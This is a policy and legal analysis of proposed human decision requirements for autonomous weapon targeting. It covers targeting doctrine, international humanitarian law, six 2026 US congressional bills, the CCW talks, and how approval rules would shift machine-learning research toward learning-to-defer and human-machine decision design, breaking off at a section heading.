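# Human decision requirements for autonomous targeting and their effect on military machine learning research

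## Targeting decisions, the laws of war and machine learning

A human decision requirement is a legal rule that a person must make, approve or be able to stop the decision to attack a target in war. Proposals for such a rule, in national bills and in international talks that began in 2013, respond mainly to autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by a person. One such weapon, the Phalanx, is a radar-guided gun that finds, tracks and fires on incoming missiles by itself, and it entered service with the United States Navy in 1980. So far, autonomous weapons have mostly fired at missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. The international lawyer Sari points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that machine learning is beginning to change this, because software that learns to recognise objects can look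 for more kinds of target in more kinds of place. A rule about who decides therefore affects what researchers build, in ways that depend on what the decision consists of.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose an army wants to destroy an enemy's mobile rocket launchers. Under NATO doctrine's procedure for planned targeting, which Sari describes in detail, a person or software must first spot vehicles of interest in drone video, satellite images and other intelligence. Software already does much of this. Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme, uses image-recognition models to mark objects in video and satellite images for analysts to examine.

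Next, in the identification step, analysts establish where the vehicle is, what it does and how much it matters to the enemy, and record this in a file. Programs can help by comparing the vehicle's shape or signals with the stored features of known launchers. Other staff then check how old the intelligence in the file is and how far its sources can be trusted. Sari thinks this check is harder to automate than the rest because it depends on qualitative judgement. But press reports describe an Israeli program, Habsora, that helps by cross-checking telephone, image and location data, for instance to see whether a flagged telephone is at a given address.

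Planners and legal advisers assess whether the launcher is a lawful target and whether attacking it would comply with the force's own rules of engagement. Targets that pass go on a list. Separate lists cover targets under special restrictions and things that nobody may strike. After an estimate of the likely harm to civilians, a commander approves a ranked list, which serves as an order to the attacking units. Software reportedly helps with the ranking too.

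By the time a weapon is ready for release, the legal assessment may be weeks old, and the staff based it on a description of the target. The crew therefore has to be reasonably certain before firing, by eye or by sensor, that the vehicle in front of them is the launcher on the list. After firing, a crew with a data link may still be able to call the weapon off before it hits, and some weapons break off on their own when the target's signal disappears.

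When a launcher appears unexpectedly, the same checks follow in quick succession, often within a single team. Sari finds that software is used at every stage of the process, but that no single system runs all of it.

### Autonomous weapons and decision support

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon system in nearly the same words as the US Department of Defense. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) classifies a weapon as autonomous if its use of force is triggered by sensor readings that match a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat of a type of military vehicle, rather than by a person choosing a specific vehicle at that moment. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous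 weapons. Sari excludes mines because they react to whatever sets them off without comparing it with anything.

A decision support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person decides on the attack. Maven and Habsora are examples. Such a system may pass its output to a weapon, but the ICRC does not class the combination as an autonomous weapon system if a person makes the decision.

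Weapons that home on radar emissions show how the line between autonomous weapons and other weapons can blur. A crew fires the American HARM missile at a particular radar already chosen as the target, and the missile's seeker only refines the aim. The Israeli Harpy also homes on radar emissions, but its operators can launch it without knowing where any radar is. It circles over an area for two hours or more, compares each emission it picks up with a stored library of hostile radars, and dives on a match. Under the usual definition, Harpy is an autonomous weapon system and HARM, used this way, is not. Yet much of the difference lies in how people use the seeker. Sari notes that a homing missile begins to fall into Harpy's category if a crew fires it with settings wide enough for it to attack any radar of a given class in a search area.

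Habsora also blurs the line between autonomous weapons and decision support. It applies no force, so someone has to act on its output before anyone is harmed. But when a program supplies both the candidate target and the evidence, the person's role can shrink to confirmation, and someone who confirms everything adds little to the decision. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) finds that both kinds of system change the role of people in targeting decisions. They still differ in how errors lead to harm. SIPRI observes that a false identification by an autonomous weapon system can lead straight to lethal action, while one by a decision support system does harm only if people act on it. How often people catch these errors is an empirical question, and much of the dispute over human decision requirements depends on the answer.

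### What "selecting a target" can mean

The people who launch a Harpy choose the category of target, hostile air-defence radars, and load the weapon's library, but the weapon finds the individual radar. The selection could be attributed to the people, the machine or both, and governments have not agreed on which. In 2018 the United Kingdom held that systems such as Phalanx detect targets according to parameters set by their controller but do not both detect and select them by their own reasoning. The ICRC counts guns of the same class as autonomous weapon systems, at least in some modes.

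The word "select" has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, it means choosing to attack one thing rather than another, and finding out what the things are is a separate task called identification. In the broad sense, it means the whole process of narrowing many candidates down to one. Sari prefers the broad sense, partly because it makes a rule harder to evade. Under the narrow sense, a system could fall outside the definition just because a person rubber-stamps the machine's choice. Under the broad sense, people do some of the selecting even with an autonomous weapon, so it is useful to ask of any system which parts of the selection a person did, and when.

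Rafael's SPICE-250, a guided bomb with image recognition, normally attacks a target that the pilot has assigned to it. If it cannot find that target, Rafael leaves it to the user's policy whether the bomb may attack something else. The company has said that it might later add automatic selection of a second target. A change of policy and a software update could therefore allow the bomb to select its own target without any change to its hardware.

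### Four legal duties

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, impose duties on people and states. Their main requirements for attackers are undisputed, but there is disagreement over whether they already require a human decision in each attack.

Distinction is the duty to attack only military targets. It protects civilians, and also soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It is easy to apply to some targets, such as warships, which are military by nature and remain so. But a civilian truck that an army borrows to carry troops is a lawful target only while it is used that way. The ICRC warns that a weapon designed to strike such trucks carries a high risk of hitting similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

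An attack on a lawful target is still unlawful under the rule of proportionality if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. For example, it may be lawful to attack a launcher in an empty field but unlawful an hour later, when the launcher is beside a crowded clinic. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit of measurement, and both change with time and place.

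Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, above all verifying the target. Sari divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the object's legal status, and confirming that this particular object is the one the force will hit. The last step is easy to overlook. An army may be sure that rocket launchers are military objects without knowing whether the vehicle on the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van, as Sari points out in a shorter piece, *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026).

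In a weapons review, a state checks whether a new weapon can be used lawfully before using it. The review covers the weapon's normal or expected conditions of use, whereas the other duties apply to each attack. Lawyers reviewing an image-guided bomb, for example, would want to know how well it distinguishes tanks from lorries at night, in fog and among decoys. If nobody can direct a weapon at a specific military target in the conditions where the state intends to use it, the weapon is indiscriminate by nature and no commander may use it.

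### Three strengths of human decision requirement

A human decision requirement can involve a person at different points in the targeting process. In the strictest form, the machine may find a target and aim at it, but a person must approve each attack before the weapon fires. In a middle form, the machine can attack without approval while a person supervises and can stop it, which is how crews use defensive guns such as the Phalanx. In the loosest form, a person decides in advance by setting limits on the kinds of target, the area and the hours, and the weapon then acts alone within them, as on a Harpy flight.

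A person who must approve each attack needs a link to the weapon and time to think. Much of the benefit of autonomy to an armed force comes from doing without these. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) mentions faster reactions and the ability to operate where communications are denied. An operator who supervises the weapon must see enough, soon enough, to know that something is wrong. When the weapon is defending against a missile seconds away, the operator's power to object may be of very little use.

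Setting limits in advance requires foresight. Boulanin and colleagues point out that the people who use an autonomous weapon system will not necessarily know the exact targets, place or time of the resulting force. The ICRC concludes that a commander must be satisfied, when activating the weapon, that every strike it might make over the whole area and period of its use would be lawful, and that only strict limits make this judgement possible. The ICRC would also require human supervision, so advance limits and supervision can be combined.

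Sari disagrees about the timing. He argues that part of the duty remains to be fulfilled after launch, because nobody can verify a particular vehicle before the weapon has found it. In the Lieber Institute piece he considers three responses. The weapon could return the decision to a person, but that amounts to approval of each attack and, he thinks, defeats the purpose of using the weapon. It could make the remaining checks itself, but assessing proportionality is widely thought to be beyond current systems. Or it could break off the attack whenever it cannot fulfil a duty that arises. This is the least technically demanding option, but it would leave many lawful targets unattacked.

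### What a trained model does

Much target-recognition software relies on a classifier, a program that takes an image or a radar signal and returns a score for how well it fits a category such as "rocket launcher". Developers supply many labelled examples instead of writing out a rule, and a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, or internal numbers, until the scores agree with the labels as closely as it can get them. The model ends up relying on whatever features went with launchers in the examples, which might be the launch tubes or the muddy tracks around them. Harpy matches the hostile emission that defines its category of target, whereas SPICE-250 uses learned proxies. Its reliability therefore depends, as Sari says, on how well those proxies correspond to the legally relevant property.

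A classifier can make two kinds of error. It produces a false positive when it labels a lorry as a launcher. If nobody intervenes, this may lead to a wrongful attack, meaning one that strikes a person or object protected by the laws of war or causes excessive civilian harm. The classifier produces a false negative when it misses a launcher, which leaves an enemy weapon in action. Raising the decision threshold, the score above which the system reports a match, tends to reduce false positives but increase false negatives.

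In a hypothetical example, 1,000 vehicles use a road and 20 of them are launchers. At one threshold, the classifier correctly flags 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other vehicles. It therefore flags 18 launchers and about 20 other vehicles, so more than half of its matches are wrong. At a higher threshold, it flags 60 per cent of the launchers and 0.2 per cent of the other vehicles, or 12 launchers and about 2 others. In general, if h is the share of launchers it flags, f the share of other vehicles it wrongly flags and p the share of launchers in the traffic, the proportion of matches that are correct is hp / (hp + f(1 − p)). This proportion falls as launchers become rarer, so a test with equal numbers of launchers and lorries is a poor guide to how often matches will be correct on a road full of civilian traffic.

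People set the threshold before launch, and the law does not specify a number. Sari collects national standards of certainty, including "more likely than not" in Norway and "reasonable certainty" in France and Spain, and argues that the right level depends on the military advantage at stake and the risk of misidentification. A score of 0.9 can be treated as a 90 per cent probability only if developers have checked that about nine in ten of the objects with that score are launchers.

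These figures hold only for conditions like those of the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, and it usually raises the error rate. For example, a model trained on summer images may do badly in snow. The ICRC lists time of day, weather and enemy countermeasures among the things that can affect a weapon's sensors and algorithms. Countermeasures make the problem harder in war because an opponent has good reason to cause the shift on purpose.

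Reinforcement learning does not require labelled examples. A model tries actions, usually in simulation, receives a numerical reward for the results, and learns to favour the actions that led to higher rewards. Researchers use it for tasks that involve a sequence of actions, such as steering an aircraft or coordinating a group of drones. A designer could reduce the reward for each simulated civilian harmed. The model would then learn to avoid harm as the simulation defines it, which may differ from how a court would define it.

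Developers can fix a model's parameters before use, so that the model in the field is the one they tested, even if its surroundings differ. They can also let it keep learning in use, but then the model used in a strike may differ from the one that passed the weapons review. The ICRC thinks a weapon would likely be indiscriminate by nature if learning could change how it functions after an attack has begun. Fixing the parameters does not remove every worry about prediction, because a fixed model can also be opaque. Buyers cannot tell from the word "learning" in a brochure whether a model is fixed. SPICE-250's maker says it learns its targets before the strike, which is compatible with a model that stays fixed from release onwards. Sari writes that if a weapon instead revised its own target profiles or thresholds, it would become hard to tell whether it was applying a person's legal judgement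 or making a new one.

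## What the proposed rules say and which stages of research they reach

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that the department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. A Secretary of Defense can change it without congressional approval. In 2026 members of Congress introduced six notable bills that would put some form of human decision requirement into statute, while diplomats in Geneva worked towards an international instrument. None of the bills had become law by the start of December 2026.

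The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive does not require human approval of each attack, so approval, supervision or limits set in advance could each satisfy it, depending on the weapon and setting. It works mainly through procedure, requiring senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the military fields it. Some categories are exempt from this review, including supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive it in cases of urgent military need, though the legal review is still required.

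### What the bills would require of a person

Five of the six are U.S. Senate bills. The earliest, Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, would prohibit the department from using artificial intelligence to employ lethal force through autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The addition of "supervision" suggests that somebody has to watch the weapon. But the bill defines neither term, so the department could probably keep deciding case by case what they require.

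Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* defines ultimate human responsibility as the ability of a commander or operator to understand the weapon's operational context, to supervise, intervene in or terminate its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law. This resembles the middle form of human decision requirement, in which a person can stop an attack. But the bill requires supervision and a means of stopping the weapon only "when appropriate given system design", and all its design duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". The maker of a weapon that flies beyond radio contact could argue that supervision does not suit the design.

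Chris Coons and Jack Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* would make it policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" under continuous human oversight. Personnel would have to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment and consistently monitor deployed weapons, and operators would keep a means of switching them off. The bill defines the levels by how dangerous the weapon is. Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk to human life if they fail, and level 2 covers those that pose moderate to high risk. These definitions do not specify whether the person in charge of a level 2 weapon must approve its attacks, watch them or only set limits on them.

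Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, assigns the duty to a "designated commander", defined as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon. This officer, who may be far from any single attack, must be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements and must exercise ultimate discretion, judgment and control over the use of force. Because one decision can cover a class of engagements, the bill does not require approval of each attack. The weapon must operate within limits on its targets, area and time, and the commander must carry out a new review before it attacks outside them.

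The HALO Act also prohibits an unmanned weapon that loses communications from selecting and engaging targets that an authorised operator has not previously selected. This might not stop a weapon like the Harpy from hunting for radars under jamming, because the clause lists "general classes or specific types of targets" alongside individual ones. A lawyer could argue that an operator who chose hostile radars as a class had already made the selection. What the safeguard covers would therefore depend on the meaning of "select", which has long been disputed.

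Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would prohibit the department from developing, buying, fielding or using autonomous weapons, outside a list of exceptions. For most attacks, a person would therefore have to select the target or a specific group of targets, although the weapon could still time the shot and home in by itself. Of the six bills, this one comes closest to permanently requiring a person to choose what each weapon attacks. The bill also covers decision support systems. A senior official would have to approve in writing any software that recommends targets for lethal operations before its operational deployment, and artificial intelligence could not substitute for accountable human judgment in decisions to use force.

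The sixth bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, which Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced in July with the Republican Tom Barrett among his cosponsors. *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from Representative Jacobs's office, reports Beyer's promise that a human decision-maker would always remain "in the loop". The bill requires only "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any decision to use a system for an intentionally lethal purpose, and oversight alone would satisfy this wording.

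A much stricter clause in the same bill would apply for five years. It would require a commander or operator to verify "any target of such system" with a source or data that does not come exclusively from artificial intelligence. Taken literally, this would forbid an attack on a target that the weapon found on its own after launch, unless a person checked it first. The clause covers AI-enabled systems as well as autonomous weapons, so it would apply to a program like Habsora.

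| Text | What a person must do | Stages reached | Main exceptions | Waiver or similar route | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Exercise appropriate levels of judgment | Review before formal development and before fielding | Supervised local defence; most semi-autonomous weapons | Deputy secretary, for urgent need | In force since 2012; revised 2023 |
| Slotkin bill | Exercise appropriate levels of judgment and supervision | Lethal use; other uses must follow the directive | None listed | Secretary, for up to a year, renewable | Introduced 17 March 2026 |
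| Gillibrand bill | Select the target or specific target group | Development, purchase, fielding and use | Supervised local defence; interception of surface-to-air missiles; non-lethal force against objects | Congress may approve a named system for three years | Introduced 2 June 2026 |
| Kelly bill | Be able to supervise and stop the weapon, where this suits the design | Design duties during development; certification before fielding | Supervised interceptors | None | Introduced 4 June 2026 |
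| HALO Act | Set limits; review any attack outside them | Design, testing, development, purchase and use; approval before formal development and fielding | Urgent defence against munitions; unarmed systems; systems that only identify targets | None | S.4697, introduced 8 June 2026 |
| Coons-Reed bill | Exercise appropriate levels of judgment; monitor | Review before prototyping or formal development, and before fielding | Ten categories, including some unmonitored weapons | Updated legal review only | Introduced 8 June 2026 |
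| Beyer bill | Oversee or approve; verify targets for five years | Use of force | Missile defence | None | H.R. 9729, introduced 16 July 2026 |

### Exceptions and waivers

Most of the bills allow for weapons like the Phalanx, which fire at missiles faster than a person can approve each shot, but the bills set different limits. The Gillibrand bill exempts supervised weapons that attack military objects in defence of a staffed base, ship or vehicle. The Coons-Reed bill does not require the defence to be local, so it would exempt any supervised weapon that attacks objects to intercept an urgent or saturating attack. Under the HALO Act, even local defence needs advance review if the weapon's engagement zone includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. Reviewers would then have to certify that the weapon can distinguish military targets from civilians in cluttered surroundings.

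Two provisions go further and would release a weapon from human control based on how well it performs. Slotkin would let the Secretary of Defense waive her limit on lethal force for up to a year at a time. The Secretary would have to certify, in person, that extraordinary national security circumstances require the waiver. The Secretary would also have to certify that the weapon is no more likely to produce a result "inconsistent with commander intent" than trained human operators doing the same job under the same conditions.

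The other provision is the tenth exception in the Coons-Reed bill. It covers a weapon that nobody continuously monitors, if the Secretary has put it through the bill's review and found it "safer and more reliable" for its intended use than the approved alternatives with continuous human supervision. The Secretary must then notify the congressional defense committees, any one of which can block the exception by objecting within 30 days. An excepted weapon is exempt from the bill's oversight duties and from its testing duties, which apply only to systems under the general policy. A separate ban on lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgment would still apply.

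Both conditions are demanding, but they measure different things. Slotkin's provision compares the weapon with trained people, who might have little help from software. A weapon could match them and still make more mistakes than a person with a good decision support system. Coons and Reed compare the weapon with supervised systems that have passed review, which is closer to the choice a commander would face. Another weakness of Slotkin's measure is that an attack can fit the commander's intent and still be unlawful, for instance if the commander misjudged the likely harm to civilians. The Coons-Reed text does not specify whose safety counts when officials decide that one weapon is "safer" than another. Either provision would require error rates for people or supervised systems, measured under comparable conditions.

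The remaining exceptions to the rules are narrower. The Coons-Reed bill allows an official to waive the updated legal review before fielding, but not the preliminary review, in response to a real conflict or for a compelling national interest. The wording is puzzling because it lets the official "temporarily waive" the review "for longer than one year". Gillibrand's bill has no waiver for autonomous weapons, but the department could petition Congress to approve a specific system. The petition would have to explain why weapons under closer human control could not do the job, and include a legal opinion on how the system would satisfy distinction and proportionality.

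### The Senate committee's draft

The Coons-Reed text advanced furthest. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included most of it in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual bill that sets defence policy. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee's Republican majority accepted the language, along with substantial portions of Kelly's bill. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) also describes Kelly's provision as an addition to the defence bill.

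The draft combines the two standards. Personnel must exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, and a weapon's design must let commanders exercise ultimate human responsibility. The association lists features that would make these requirements more specific: operators must be able to supervise the weapon, stop it, take manual control when it fails, and see adequate data on what it is doing. The weapon must also keep records of how it selected targets. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". How strict that prohibition is depends on how officials interpret "appropriate".

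The committee's draft would also write the directive's review process into law, set criteria for testing, and create a repository of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's test office would have to ensure that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon has cut that office's proposed budget by two-thirds. The committee adopted a ban on letting a machine decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but left out Gillibrand's wider ban on using artificial intelligence to select nuclear targets. It kept the policy of maximising the use of autonomy.

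The committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that a motion to begin debate in the full Senate then failed on 14 July, with 50 votes for and 46 against. Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the bill's overall cost. The autonomous weapons provisions do not appear to have been the obstacle.

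The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. It includes a programme for reporting failures of military artificial intelligence and, according to Inside Unmanned Systems, would also require updates to the policy on autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association calls it "sparer" than the Senate text, so the detailed Senate language could still be dropped in negotiations between the chambers.

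The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) explains that in mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a common text, with Democrats due to take control of both chambers in January. The final bill was still unsettled in early December. For example, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that a planned command for autonomous warfare had uncertain support in Congress. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

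### The treaty talks

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties work by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. Since 2023 a group of government experts has been assigned to draft elements of an instrument without deciding in advance whether it would be legally binding.

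The group agreed on a set of elements in September 2026. The General Assembly committee that deals with disarmament also voted on the issue that autumn. A majority can pass a resolution there, but the resolution does not bind states to a rule on targeting. The convention's Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument, but again left open whether the instrument would be a binding protocol or a political declaration.

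Russia has long maintained that the existing laws of war are sufficient, and it opposes a new treaty. The United States has also argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, and has preferred non-binding measures such as the political declaration on military artificial intelligence that it launched in 2023. American diplomats have resisted "meaningful human control" as a standard. They think a weapon should be judged by whether it carries out the commander's intentions, and that more manual control does not always make this more likely. Slotkin's waiver uses the same standard for performance.

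The ICRC has recommended binding rules since 2021. These rules would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and those that apply force against people. All other autonomous weapons would be subject to strict limits on use and to human supervision. Many of the states that seek a treaty, among them Austria, Mexico and Costa Rica, favour a similar mix of bans and restrictions. They often describe the aim as meaningful human control, but they have not agreed on what a person must do to exercise it.

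An open mandate allows both camps to keep negotiating, but it doesn't settle how far a treaty would reach into research. A treaty could prohibit the development of autonomous weapons as well as their use, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for chemical weapons, or it could regulate only how armed forces conduct attacks.

### Where the rules would meet research

Military research usually moves from general studies and laboratory experiments to prototypes, then to formal development of a particular weapon, purchase and use. The Beyer bill applies only to the last stage. The department could design, train and test any kind of autonomous weapon, and the new duties would begin when the armed forces used it. The bill would also require a report on how often its procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force, which would give Congress some evidence of how much they hinder military operations.

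Slotkin's prohibition likewise covers the use of lethal force. But her bill would require all other uses of artificial intelligence in autonomous weapons to be consistent with the directive of January 2023, and it refers to waivers for "formal development". Pentagon lawyers might conclude that this makes the directive's review of new development projects a statutory duty. The Kelly bill covers design more clearly, because its requirements apply to systems that the department develops. Its firm checkpoint comes later, before fielding, when the director of testing would have to certify any weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision. Significant software updates would require another test.

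Under the directive and the HALO Act, officials review a weapon before formal development, which leaves room for earlier experiments. The Coons-Reed bill would require a review earlier, at the decision to begin prototyping. An official would then have to verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that plans exist for realistic testing, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

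The early gate is a problem because a team may need a prototype to find out how a model behaves around civilians. The bill partly addresses this by requiring only test plans at that stage and leaving demonstrated performance to the review before fielding. The bill's effect on research would still depend largely on when officials decide that a model in a simulator has become a prototype.

The HALO Act's requirements for covered weapons apply earlier than its approval step, because they take effect whenever the department "designs, tests, develops" such a weapon. An experimental version might therefore need the same operator controls, records and safeguards as a finished one. Systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets are exempt from these requirements, but the bill's testing rules would still apply to them if they are part of a covered weapon. The testing rules allow, but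 do not require, tests of whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject a recommendation.

The Coons-Reed bill and the HALO Act could treat a retrained model differently. Under the Coons-Reed bill, an approval lasts three years and covers any "substantially similar variant". The HALO Act requires a new review before formal development and another before fielding if the algorithms, intended targets, environment or expected enemy countermeasures differ materially from those that officials approved. A team that retrained its classifier on winter images might need no new approval under the Coons-Reed bill but two under the HALO Act, depending on how officials judged the change.

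International law already applies to early work on weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to conduct a legal review during a weapon's "study, development, acquisition or adoption". The United States is not a party to the protocol, but its own policies require legal reviews. The duty to review a weapon does not forbid a state from studying it, even if the state could not lawfully use it.

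None of the American texts forbids basic research or publication, or stops a university or company from working on autonomy outside a Defense Department programme. The Gillibrand bill comes closest to a ban on research, because it says the department may not "develop" most autonomous weapons and does not define that word. The bill excludes controlled testing and experimentation from "operational deployment", but this exempts them only from the separate approval process for deployment. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis*, from Senator Gillibrand's office, describes the section as a prohibition on "general deployment", which is narrower than the bill's wording.

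The route through Congress has a similar gap. The Secretary may request permission to develop, buy or field a system, but the bill explicitly bars only fielding it before Congress approves, so it is unclear whether development could start sooner. The department could pay a team to train a model that recognises rocket launchers for a weapon whose operator selects the target. If the team put the same model into a weapon that selected launchers itself, the project would fall under the ban.

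## How a human decision rule would change what researchers work on

Suppose laboratories in two countries are each training a model to recognise military vehicles in drone video. In one country, the law lets a weapon attack based on the model's result alone. In the other, a person must approve each attack first, which is the strictest form of human decision requirement. Both laboratories could start with the same images and the same kind of network, but their models' mistakes would cause harm in different ways, so the researchers have reason to work on different problems.

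Nobody seems to have studied a real project before and after such a change in the law, so one has to infer the effects from published machine-learning methods, most of them civilian, and from how defence departments already steer research.

| | The machine may decide | A person must approve each attack |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Fewest errors by machine and person together, including the choice of which cases to refer | Fewest errors in the decisions people make with the model's help |
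| Training data | Labelled images, plus records of how people judge such images | Labelled images, plus records of how people judge them with different displays |
| Error measure | Wrong attacks by the machine, errors in referred cases, and the cost of referral | False matches that people approve and real targets that they reject |
| User interface | Needed for referred cases and for supervision | Needed for every proposed attack |
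| Computing and communications | Enough computing power on the weapon to finish alone; a link is optional | A link that carries the evidence out and the answer back in time |
| Tests | The model in many conditions, and its choice of cases to refer | The model and its operators together, at a realistic pace |

### Learning when to ask a person

A weapon that may attack by itself can still pass some cases to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, worked out how to train a model for this kind of arrangement, which they call learning to defer. Training looks for the model and the referral rule that together give the lowest expected value of

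(1 − r) · M + r · (H + c)

M is the model's loss, a number that measures how bad its answer is in a given case. H is the person's loss in the same case, and c is a penalty for referral, which accounts for things such as delay or an analyst's time. r is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the model handles it, so only one half of the sum counts in any case. The model should therefore refer a case when H + c has a lower expected value than M.

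For example, suppose every error counts as a loss of 1, and that for vehicles half hidden by trees, the model is wrong 10 per cent of the time and an analyst 5 per cent. If referring a vehicle to the analyst adds a loss of 0.02, the total expected loss with referral is 0.07, compared with 0.10 for the model alone, so the model should refer it. If jamming slows the link and raises the loss from referral to 0.08, the total becomes 0.13, and the model should classify the vehicle without referral, even though the analyst is still more accurate.

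Most earlier models with an option to pass applied the same penalty to every referral, however well the person would do. Madras and colleagues prove that this is a special case of their method, in which the person's loss is constant. In their example, a model is bad at detecting a type of skin cancer without pigment, but the doctor is even worse, so the model should answer even when its confidence is low. The same could be true of detecting vehicles under camouflage nets. In experiments with simulated decision-makers, some accurate, some biased and some inconsistent, models that learned to defer made the whole system more accurate or fairer.

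Later work made the method more flexible. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) allows the penalty for a referral to combine the expert's error with a fixed amount, as H + c does. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) trains the classifier and the referral rule together, with a weight that makes the model concentrate on examples the expert gets wrong. A vehicle model trained this way could become good at the cases analysts tend to get wrong. It might be poor at the cases they find easy, but this would do little harm as long as it referred those cases to them.

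Someone has to choose the numbers used to calculate M and H. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses signal detection theory, which assigns a value to each correct detection, false alarm, correct rejection and miss. In this model, those values can lead the operator and the automation to choose different actions. If the machine is allowed to decide, the value a researcher assigns to striking a civilian lorry, relative to missing a launcher, helps determine when the weapon fires. The researcher therefore makes part of the targeting decision in a laboratory, months before the strike.

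### What approval leaves to optimise

An approval rule fixes r at 1 for every proposed attack, so the model's loss drops out of the sum and only H + c is left. In the set-up of Madras and colleagues, this would leave a researcher with nothing to train, because a person who receives a referred case decides without using the model's answer. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of joint decision-making by people and machines, finds that this is typical. Systems that learn to abstain have no formally defined interaction with the person, who may start work only after the model has abstained. Under an approval rule, that interaction would be the main subject of research.

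Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, come closer to what such a laboratory would need. Their system chooses both which expert handles a case and what extra information that expert receives, with a penalty for each choice. If the law fixes the expert, the system only has to choose the advice a that minimizes the expected value of H(a) + c(a), where the person's loss H and the penalty c now both depend on what the person sees. This reduction is an inference from their result, which they did not apply to weapons. They show that, for a given expert, advice is worth having exactly when it reduces the expected loss by more than its penalty. For the vehicle project, the advice might be a close-up, a second sensor's reading or the vehicle's route over the past hour.

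The machine would still choose which vehicles to propose. Madras and colleagues describe a simple classifier with two thresholds. It outputs "no" for scores below the lower threshold and "yes" for scores above the upper one, and passes everything in between to a person. An approval rule removes the upper threshold, since no score is high enough to allow an attack without a person's approval. The lower threshold remains, and the machine discards vehicles that score below it without anyone looking at them. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) finds that users still lack practical guidance on where to set the two thresholds. They would still need guidance on the lower one, which affects workload because a low setting sends analysts more vehicles to check.

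The hypothetical road from earlier shows how the error measure changes. The classifier flagged 12 launchers and about 2 other vehicles at the stricter setting, and 18 launchers and about 20 other vehicles at the looser one. A laboratory building a weapon that attacks without human approval would probably need the stricter setting. With human approval, it could choose the looser one and rely on analysts to reject the false matches. If they rejected 90 per cent of the false matches and none of the launchers, the weapon would hit 18 launchers and about 2 other vehicles, which is better than the machine alone at the stricter setting. If they rejected only half of the false matches, it would hit about 10 other vehicles.

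The number of mistaken attacks is the number of false matches multiplied by (1 − d), where d is the share of false matches that people reject. Under an approval rule, researchers would most want to raise d. But d is an average, and it could mislead them. Analysts may easily reject an ice-cream van that the model flagged but accept a lorry, because the blurred picture that fooled the model can fool them too. Madras and colleagues assume that the person has information the model lacks. An analyst who has only the model's data loses that advantage, so some of the most useful research might be on giving analysts independent evidence.

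### New data and new tests

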